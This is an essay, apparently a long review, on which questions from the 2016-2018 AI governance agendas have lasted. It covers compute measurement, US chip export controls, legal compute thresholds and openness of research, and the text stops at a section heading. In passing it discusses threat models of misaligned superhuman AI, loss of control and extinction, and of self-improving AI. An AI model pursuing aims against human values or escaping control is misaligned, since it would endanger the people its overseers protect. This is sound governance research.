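# Which questions from the 2016 to 2018 AI governance agendas proved durable

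## What the agendas of 2016 to 2018 asked, and how to tell whether a question lasted

AI governance is the study of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It has been a named research field for about ten years. Between 2016 and 2018 a small group of researchers, most of them at or close to the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, wrote the founding agendas, a handful of papers, reports and statements of principle about the questions that societies would have to answer as AI grew more powerful. The most systematic is Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda of about fifty pages.

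AI has since become a large industry and a matter of law and diplomacy, so we can now ask which of the questions were good ones. People who look back on the founding agendas usually name five that lasted, which are how governments should treat computing power, when developers should withhold their research and models, whether competition pushes developers to neglect safety, how rivals could check that the others keep an agreement, and who should share in the gains. They usually name three that faded, which are whether one state or company could use AI to dominate all the others, what institutions humanity would build if it could cooperate well enough, and what special rules would suit superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks. Whether they are right depends on which questions the agendas actually contained and on what counts as lasting.

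### The authors and the AI of their time

In 2018 Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, which was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI had only five full-time researchers that year, along with a network of affiliates, and its funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies (GovAI 2018). The same names recur across the founding texts. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute and whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, wrote or co-wrote three of them. Dafoe thanked about forty people for comments and conversations, among them Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. When the founding texts agree about what matters, the agreement is largely among people in one circle.

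AI at the time was narrow. Each trained system solved one kind of problem and could not carry the skill over to another as a person would. Ben Garfinkel, the executive director of GovAI, wrote in its latest annual report (2026) that when the organisation began, ten years earlier, the most impressive systems were "more or less toys". The AI laboratory DeepMind, for instance, had built programs that could beat the best human players at the board game Go and at certain Atari games. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that systems were approaching or had passed human level at translation, face recognition and sorting images, yet still failed common-sense puzzles such as Winograd schemas, which require working out what a pronoun refers to. The founding agendas are therefore mostly about systems that did not exist at the time.

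Some forecasts were available when the agendas were written. Dafoe had helped run a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave roughly a 10% chance that AI would outperform all humans at all tasks within a decade, and roughly 25% within two. He used these figures in the introduction to his agenda and warned in a footnote that nobody knew whether the respondents could estimate probabilities well.

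### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe's first draft is dated July 2017, and version 1.0 is dated 27 August 2018. He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, and mentioned in particular the effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. That readership explains his stated focus on extreme risks. He noted that this focus did not imply that such risks were probable, or even that they were the most important ones. He said he wrote more about risks than opportunities because risks often need attention earlier, the market is less likely to deal with them, and people mind losing what they have.

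His central term was transformative AI, by which he meant advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He deliberately set the bar between AI that reorganises an industry and AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Part of his reasoning was that world-changing inventions seldom look important at first. Most people who saw an early steam engine would not have guessed how much it would change.

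He asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading laboratory concludes that one big push of 6 to 24 months would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, strategy and possibly AI research itself. Nobody would know which ability would arrive first, how the abilities would combine, or how hard it would be to build the systems safely. He defined the governance problem as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

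Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk. One was robust totalitarianism, in which lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites and leaders, and leave democracies open to capture. Another was war between great powers, perhaps nuclear, either because AI gave an extreme advantage to whoever struck first or because it sped up a crisis beyond what people could manage. A third was that developers would build broadly superhuman systems whose aims did not match human values, which could end in extinction. He thought this much more likely if laboratories or countries were racing. The fourth, less familiar risk was value erosion from competition, in which actors repeatedly face a steep trade-off between what they ultimately value and what they must do to keep up with rivals, and the losses add up without any single disaster.

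All four are externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. They also cross borders and generations, which makes them hard for any one government to manage. This is why Dafoe considered institutions so important. He thought people could radically reduce the risks with the right institutions, and feared that only a technical miracle would be enough without them.

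The agenda has three parts, which he explained by comparing them to building a new city. The technical landscape covers what AI could do, how soon, from what inputs and how safely. He compared it to the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security, and is like the conflict among developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the same land. Ideal governance is like the master plan, and covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough and the values those institutions should serve.

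The parts depend on each other, most clearly on the subject of safety. Dafoe wanted researchers to estimate what he called the safety production function, or how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, time, talent and computing power. He described a range of views on how much preventing catastrophe adds to the cost of developing a system, from perhaps 1 to 10% on an easy view, to 10 to 100% on a middling view, to more than 100% on a hard view. If safety takes few resources and being slightly ahead brings little reward, ordinary politics is probably enough. If safety takes many resources and a small lead is worth a great deal, every developer has a reason to skimp on safety, and the political part of the agenda becomes much harder. How drastic the institutions need to be thus depends on a technical quantity that nobody knew in 2018.

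He said he had deliberately not ranked his questions, but he gave some hints about priorities. He wrote that international security was "potentially most importantly" affected, that much of domestic politics mattered less if general AI was going to arrive within ten years, and that ideal governance was the least developed part of the document and of the field.

### The other founding texts

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated "Racing to the Precipice" as a technical report in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. It presents a mathematical model of teams that compete to build powerful AI first and can move faster by skimping on safety. Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017) examined what would follow if developers shared their work freely or withheld parts of it.

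Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), a chapter first written in 2016 and revised in 2018, assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive this century. They asked which desirable properties of a policy, or desiderata, would then matter more than in ordinary times. They called their method a vector field because it gives a direction of change from many political starting points. For example, people who care a great deal about economic equality and people who care little can both learn whether superintelligence is a reason to care more.

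Two of the texts are statements of principle. The Future of Life Institute drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles with participants at a January 2017 conference in California. They include pledges to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race and to share the benefits of AI widely. OpenAI promised in its April 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building general AI before OpenAI did. It also expected to publish less of its research over time for safety and security reasons.

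"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many co-authors published in February 2018, dealt most closely with the technology of the day. It surveyed how criminals, states and others might misuse AI and how to forecast and prevent such misuse. According to GovAI, more than fifty news outlets covered it.

### What other people were asking

These texts are a selection, and other researchers in the same years asked different questions. Bostrom and colleagues listed some of the rival debates: the ethics of autonomous weapons, surveillance, the design of domestic regulation, and fairness, accountability and transparency when algorithms make decisions about people. Legal scholars, including Matthew Scherer, worked on regulation. Defence analysts worried about accidents and escalation. Richard Danzig wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington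 think tank, about militaries losing control of technologies that they adopt in pursuit of superiority, while Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation studied how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. A 2017 report to the US Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, called current AI "weak on the 'ilities'", such as reliability and accountability. Dafoe cited the defence reports and built on them. He wrote much less about fairness. No heading in his table of contents concerns discrimination, and he used the case of Google's photo service labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas to show that a quick technical patch does not generalise. Starting from the fairness literature of 2018 would give a different list of questions, and probably a different set that lasted.

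### Three tests

A question is durable here if people still ask it in 2025 and 2026 and it has shaped a rule, a contract or a practice. It can be durable even if the answer the founders expected has not held up.

The easiest test to apply is whether people still ask the question, because researchers keep writing agendas. Matthijs Maas, one of the people Dafoe thanked in 2018, reviewed the literature five years later in *Advanced AI Governance* (2023). Like Dafoe, he divided the field into three parts, but his were different: work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and with what levers, and work that makes concrete proposals. Nearly all of Dafoe's technical landscape appears in the first part, as research on the forms, paths and timelines of advanced AI. His ideal governance is harder to find. Maas's summary lists ethics and political theory as one of several lenses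 on the problem, next to abstract models and historical cases, and the forward-looking part of the review consists of measures a government could adopt, such as licensing, pauses in development and bilateral agreements. Maas remarked that researchers had so far done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting such proposals. His definition of the field still includes "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions", the same words Dafoe had used to explain ideal governance.

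*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, is a good present-day agenda to compare with Dafoe's. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that thinks the current course of AI development will likely lead to human extinction. Their agenda sorts about 400 research questions by four scenarios: an internationally coordinated halt to dangerous AI development, a US national project that races for control of the technology, a continuation of light regulation, and a standoff in which countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. Dafoe refused to recommend a course, but Barnett and Scher recommend the halt and call the alternatives unacceptably dangerous. The table lists their questions beside his.

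| Question | Its place in Dafoe | Its place in Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | An input to AI progress that researchers should measure, with talent, data, insight and money | How controls on specialised chips could sustain a moratorium, and what computing power to monitor |
| Publication | A section on controlling and closing AI research | How developers can secure model weights and algorithmic secrets |
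| Racing | Sections on race dynamics and on ending a race | What would reduce racing between nations and between companies |
| Verification | A passage on third-party standards, verification and enforcement | What could move countries from threats of sabotage to an agreement with verification |
| Benefit-sharing | Redistribution, under domestic politics; commitments to share future wealth, under ideal governance | A possible inducement for countries to join an agreement |
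| A single dominant power | Decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination | How a US national project might achieve such an advantage |
| Ideal governance | One of three parts | No part of its own; each scenario raises the question of a successful end-state |
| Rules for superintelligence | The desiderata of Bostrom and colleagues, under values | The premise of the whole agenda, with a halt as the preferred rule |

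If a question only had to still be asked to count as durable, almost all the questions from these agendas would qualify. The question of a single dominant power is usually counted as lost, but it is an explicit research question in the 2025 document, and that whole document is about superintelligence. Only ideal governance clearly gets less attention than it did.

The comparison deserves some suspicion, however, because Dafoe's document contains so many questions that almost any later agenda is bound to overlap with it. He himself warned that it could feel like a "firehose". The overlap is also not independent evidence, since he thanked two of MIRI's leading researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The differences may be more informative. Barnett and Scher also name four core risks, and three of them (loss of control over AI, war, and authoritarian lock-in) closely match Dafoe's. Their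 fourth is misuse by malicious actors, which Dafoe treated as a near-term security challenge rather than a core risk. Their list omits his fourth, value erosion from competition.

Agendas from outside the think tanks show a narrower overlap. Anthropic (2026) chose four areas of work for its new research arm, the Anthropic Institute: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in use, and AI-driven research and development. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the economic area includes who captures the gains, which is the question of benefit-sharing. Two months later, Anthropic published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), with a commitment of $200 million and the sharing of AI's benefits among its aims. In the statement that launched the institute, Anthropic asked who in the world should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves,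 and how such systems should be governed. This is very nearly the case of Dafoe's imagined laboratory, now raised by a real one. Dafoe listed self-improving AI in the technical part of his agenda, among the ways progress might suddenly speed up, but it is not one of the eight questions that people usually score. It is the subject of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose proposals for governments include ways to pace automated research, tools to verify agreements about that pace, and war games.

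Shaping a rule or practice is a more demanding condition, and some questions that researchers still study do not meet it. In 2018, Dafoe wanted researchers to measure compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, in order to forecast progress. In 2025, researchers at GovAI forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds through 2028, to inform regulation. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer, so compute now helps determine whom a regulator supervises. Researchers are also studying more carefully than ever how to verify limits on AI research itself, but that work has not yet led to a binding rule. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), MIRI's Technical Governance Team catalogued 28 mechanisms by which governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden research.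 The international agreement the team had in mind is a draft by researchers, which no state has signed.

A question meets the condition if somebody writing a rule or a contract had to answer it, whether or not any legislator had read Dafoe. A regulator may settle on computing power because it is easier to count than intelligence, and would perhaps have done so without the founding agendas. How much credit the founders deserve for this is harder to establish.

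An expected answer can be checked only where the founders gave one, and they often listed questions without doing so. Dafoe did give one about AI advisers. He thought that personal advisers could help ordinary citizens take part in politics with better information and less effort, and so strengthen them against the state and elites. He also guessed that such advisers would need something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason across many domains, and would therefore come late in the sequence of transformative developments. By the start of 2026, Garfinkel was writing in GovAI's report that ordinary people spend large parts of their days chatting with AI systems to learn and work, and sometimes for friendship. Dafoe's guess about the order of events therefore looks wrong. Someone who believes that today's assistants are already close to general intelligence could reply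 that he was right about what advisers would require and wrong only about the date. Either way, wide use of these assistants does not show whether they leave citizens better informed or stronger against the state.

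## Computing power: from a forecasting input to a legal threshold

To forecast AI progress, Dafoe wanted researchers to find out how much compute each leading company and country held, how quickly a newcomer could buy more, and how much an AI system's performance improves as its developer adds compute. He also asked for models of the ratio between the compute needed to train a system and the compute needed to run it. When training takes a lot of compute and running takes little, a developer that has just finished training can use the same machines to run thousands of copies. One of the main objections to regulating AI through compute now centres on that ratio.

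In a few places he treated compute as something that people might seize or restrict. One of his routes to sudden progress was a hardware overhang, a large stock of machines that becomes far more useful after an algorithmic breakthrough. Among the factors that might affect a race between developers, he listed insecure compute, meaning machines so poorly protected that an expansionist group could take them over. In his section on closing research he asked what models exist for closing "AI research or assets (like compute)". He mentioned compute there only as an example, but governments have since made control over it a central part of their AI policy.

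In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, observed that hardware production offers "one tangible point of control" because it is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to hide. He expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role because of where the companies that design and make the chips are, and he thought competition over semiconductors would make machine learning a flashpoint between the United States and China. He also warned that this control might not last, because researchers might find ways to train systems on far fewer examples, and people worried about losing access to chips would have a reason to look for them. Dafoe cited Hwang's paper five months later, in a footnote about measuring inputs.

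### How fast training compute has grown

Dafoe took his most striking figure from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both at OpenAI in 2018. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that the compute used in well-known training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program of 2017. Amodei and Hernandez put the doubling time at about 3.5 months (OpenAI's page now gives 3.4). A 3.5-month doubling time means that the compute in the largest runs was growing about elevenfold a year.

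Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, compute doubles about every five months. Over eight years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by roughly 400,000, while the elevenfold annual growth implied by a 3.5-month doubling time multiplies it by roughly 200 million.

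Amodei and Hernandez's estimate uses headline results in games, vision and language that took a lot of compute for their time, while Epoch AI's follows the top five language models. Epoch's longer series shows growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010. Either Amodei and Hernandez covered a period of unusually fast growth, or their choice of headline results made growth look faster than it was. They wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but they expected cost to limit it eventually. At the time, the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars.

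Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training compute had been doubling about every six months, while performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Better chips therefore explain growth of perhaps 30 to 40% a year, and developers must have roughly tripled their spending each year to get the rest. This growth probably cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, each year's largest run will need a share of the world's chips about one and a half times as large as the year before. Developers can put off the need for a larger share by training for longer, but not for many years.

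Only a few organisations can afford a frontier training run, so training compute became a convenient way for regulators to identify which developers to watch.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote the fullest statement of why governments should act on compute in particular, comparing it with the other things a developer needs. Heim and several of his co-authors were at GovAI. The group credited Hwang as one of the first people to see the case for acting on compute.

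Data and algorithms are information, which a company can keep secret but anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is published. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. People are hard to count and compare, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control what they think and work on. Chips are physical objects. While one developer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever has the chip can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it.

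Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip many developers were using at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Chips are also much easier to measure than a laboratory's talent, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed.

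Finally, few companies make AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the most advanced sizes, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Epoch AI now attributes a little over 60% of all AI computing capacity to Nvidia chips, and much of the remainder to Google and Amazon, which design their own. The two Nvidia figures measure different things, so they do not show that its position collapsed. But a government that relied on Nvidia alone to track AI computing capacity would miss a good deal of it.

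Sastry and colleagues admitted that AI training can be hard to detect. A state could hide a data centre underground. Satellite pictures may show where a data centre is but not what its machines are computing, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Detection would become harder still if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

People who proposed regulating training also had to explain why governments should do so at all, since most regulation deals with how people use a product. They answered that running one copy of a trained model takes little compute, so nobody could reliably find every copy. Thieves could also steal a model and run it abroad, and some models might do harm far from where they run, for instance by helping to design a pathogen. Governments could see the activity more easily before that, during training, while it was still large and concentrated.

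Governments can use compute in two ways, and the United States has done both. They can control who may buy chips, and they can use the number of operations in a training run to decide which models need scrutiny.

### American controls on chip exports

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. The motive was rivalry with China, above all over military technology. Officials had to define which chips counted as powerful, and Nvidia repeatedly designed products that fell just outside the definition.

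The official measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, slightly over the limit of 4,800. The 2022 definition also covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but slower connections, and later the H800, a similar version of the H100. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection condition, and both products needed licences. Because the definition was written with training in mind, Nvidia could then offer the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory that makes it good at running models.

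American policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined by training compute. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August arranged to receive 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 scores almost 16,000 on the official measure, more than six times the H20's score. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips of that class and began to review applications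 case by case. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20 and urged them to use domestic chips.

Hwang was right that governments would use trade policy in this way, but physical chips have not proved easy to withhold. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case about the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The reversals in policy also show that a government can trade the controls away for revenue or goodwill. Even so, the controls slowed and complicated Chinese purchases for several years, and it is hard to imagine a comparable attempt to restrict the movement of algorithms.

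### Thresholds in law

Three rules use training compute to sort models. Each counts operations, meaning single additions or multiplications.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests | Biden signed it in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
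| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | These duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

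Legislators chose thresholds that would cover the most advanced models of the day and few others, and nobody claims that danger begins at exactly 10^25 operations. The Californian threshold is ten times the European one, a gap that frontier models cross in about 17 months if their training compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is fifty times the European threshold and five times the Californian one.

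A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties such as technical documentation.

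Developers largely report on themselves. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared American, European and Chinese rules with the technical tools available. They found that developers could comply with the duty to report a large training run, but that the duty was hard to enforce because nobody had a method to verify whether someone was training a large model. They mentioned a possible remedy, chips that limit or report how many computations they perform, which would also matter for checking compliance with a treaty. Sastry and colleagues suggested that cloud companies should know who their customers are and report unusually large jobs. The 2023 order contained a limited version of that duty, for foreign customers, which ended when Trump revoked the order.

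### When a training run crosses the line

Anyone with a few facts about a model can estimate how many operations its training used and compare the total with a legal threshold. Amodei and Hernandez described two methods for making this estimate in 2018, and both still work.

The more accurate one counts the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a large number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again. Two operations times three gives the rule of thumb:

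operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The run takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations, which is below the European threshold. The model would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, or at about 8 trillion if it had 200 billion parameters. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

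The other method estimates computing power from the number of chips and how long they ran. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that training achieves about a third of a chip's theoretical speed. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about 18 days to do 10^25 operations. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has and how long it used them can therefore roughly check what the company reports. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, but for AlexNet the two methods agreed within about 10%.

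Operations are harder to count for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters, of which only about 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25 operations, but the computer only does arithmetic with the active ones, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24. That is about a third of the European threshold, although the model performed about as well as the leading American models of a few months earlier. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls.

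### The case against thresholds, and the replies

DeepSeek's model illustrates an objection that Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, had already made in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier because developers find better data and algorithms. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra compute, for example by giving it tools or prompting it to reason in steps. She thought the thresholds governments had set were short-sighted and likely to fail. She proposed thresholds that adjust to the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

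Compute thresholds can also miss narrow systems that are dangerous despite using little compute, a limit that Sastry and colleagues acknowledged in their own approach. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models to address this. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, cited a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but lighter duties.

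Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to criticism of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and said that regulators should use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Few other measures share its advantages for that purpose. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute also costs little to measure, and developers cannot easily reduce it without losing some performance.

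Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would be a better guide to risk if the tests were good, but Reuel and colleagues reported in 2024 that no test existed for many kinds of risk. If a threshold is used as a filter, a harmless model above the line only means some extra paperwork and testing for its developer. Missing a dangerous model below the line is more serious, and Hooker's objection still applies here, because better algorithms will keep producing more capable models with the same compute. The Commission can partly address this by changing its number and designating smaller models, provided that it acts quickly.

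The ratio that Dafoe asked about creates a harder problem. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers were getting more of their improvements from inference, the computing a model does when somebody uses it. A model can produce better answers if it works longer on each question, so a model below a training threshold might match one above it if it uses enough inference. Sastry and colleagues had noted a simple version of this in a footnote, in which somebody runs many copies of a smaller model and picks the best answer. Regulators find it much harder to count compute spread over millions of questions than compute in one training run. Ord also expected less need for enormous single data centres, which would weaken the claim that compute is easy to detect.

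It is unclear how far the balance between training and inference has shifted. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that most computing with neural networks was already inference, and Sastry and colleagues cited an Nvidia estimate of 80 to 90%. Those figures cover the whole economy, and the split can differ for a single leading developer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, out of roughly $6 billion on compute. That leaves about 70% for research and training, though the estimate excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, and 2024 was before most people had access to models that reason at length. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing capacity of five leading developers. Dafoe had asked for such figures for each main organisation, but the ratio of training to running costs cannot be worked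 out from a developer's total capacity.

Even within research and development, a threshold applies to only part of the spending. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute, using new evidence that became available after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market. Much of the rest goes on experiments and unreleased versions. Two companies could therefore report training runs of the same size but have spent very different amounts on the research behind them.

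The case of GPT-5 suggests that the most capable model need not be the one trained with the most compute. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, its flagship of August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. Epoch thought that OpenAI had gained more, in the time available, from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards success, than from training a bigger one. It expected the reversal to be temporary, since OpenAI could later scale up reinforcement learning too. The case is weak evidence against thresholds, because both models were probably above the European one and would still have been covered. It is stronger evidence against rules that impose heavier duties the more compute a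 model used.

Partly because of these problems, some lawmakers and researchers have shifted their focus from the model to the company. SB 53 requires a developer that has crossed the compute threshold to publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Illinois's audit law also has a revenue criterion. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, goes further and proposes choosing whom to regulate mainly by features of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. A company's accounts are easier to check than its training logs, and they don't become outdated when algorithms become more efficient. Research spending would also include the experiments that a threshold for single models misses.

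Revenue is a worse measure than research spending for this purpose, because a company can do frontier research long before it earns anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. Under SB 53, such a company would not have to publish a safety framework even if it trained the largest model in the world. California still uses compute to decide which developers the law covers, and uses revenue to decide how much to require of them.

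## Publication: when to withhold research and models

A government can stop a shipment of chips, but anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model once it is published. The founders therefore also asked when developers should withhold their work. Dafoe observed in 2018 that researchers did basic AI research in the open because they wanted recognition and believed in scientific openness. The work that companies kept private mostly applied existing techniques to products.

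Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a strategic military or economic asset. He asked how a state might close AI research, at what point it would and should step in, and what earlier attempts to close off other technologies could teach. He also wrote that if a race between developers was likely, and a close race was more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it would arguably be better for the leaders to keep their abilities from spreading.

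### Bostrom's argument about openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, circulated as a technical report in 2016 and published in a journal in 2017, gave the question its fullest treatment. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. But he pointed out that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others, for instance by publishing its safety techniques and goals while keeping its code secret. Even the most open laboratories of the day could have gone further by installing always-on webcams so that outsiders could listen to their meetings.

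Bostrom thought that almost any form of greater openness was good in the short term, since it spreads useful tools at very little cost. Over a few years the effect is harder to predict. Companies invest in new ideas partly because they can profit from having them exclusively, and a law that forced every developer to be open might reduce that investment. Bostrom could not say whether such a law would speed up or slow down progress, but a single laboratory that chose to share its basic research would probably speed it up. Companies also had a selfish reason to let their researchers publish, since the best researchers wanted papers that would show other employers what they could do.

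His long-term argument concerns the period just before somebody builds superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that designing and testing a way to control the system takes six months after the rest of it works. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a few weeks' lead may lose that lead to somebody less careful if it stops to do the same. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

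Bostrom also saw several benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for co-founding OpenAI. It also lets outsiders look for dangers. Outside critics may help more with safety than with performance, because developers get constant feedback on how well a system performs but much less on how safe it is, and so can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Bostrom was less convinced that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because laboratories that share code might all build systems with the same flaw.

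The balance between these considerations depends partly on whose welfare counts. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence sooner, if it would greatly extend lives. Giving future generations equal weight makes avoiding extinction much more important. In that case, Bostrom thought openness about code and science had a serious drawback, though openness about safety techniques still looked clearly good.

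He noticed that developers might avoid much of the downside of openness by starting open and closing later, since whatever they published in 2017 would probably have spread anyway by the time advanced AI arrived. But a developer that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. OpenAI took roughly this course. It wrote in its Charter that it expected to publish less, but that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

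People who worried about AI safety disagreed with one another. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to create general AI and decide its values. Dafoe cited her essay alongside Bostrom's paper.

### Proposals for withholding research

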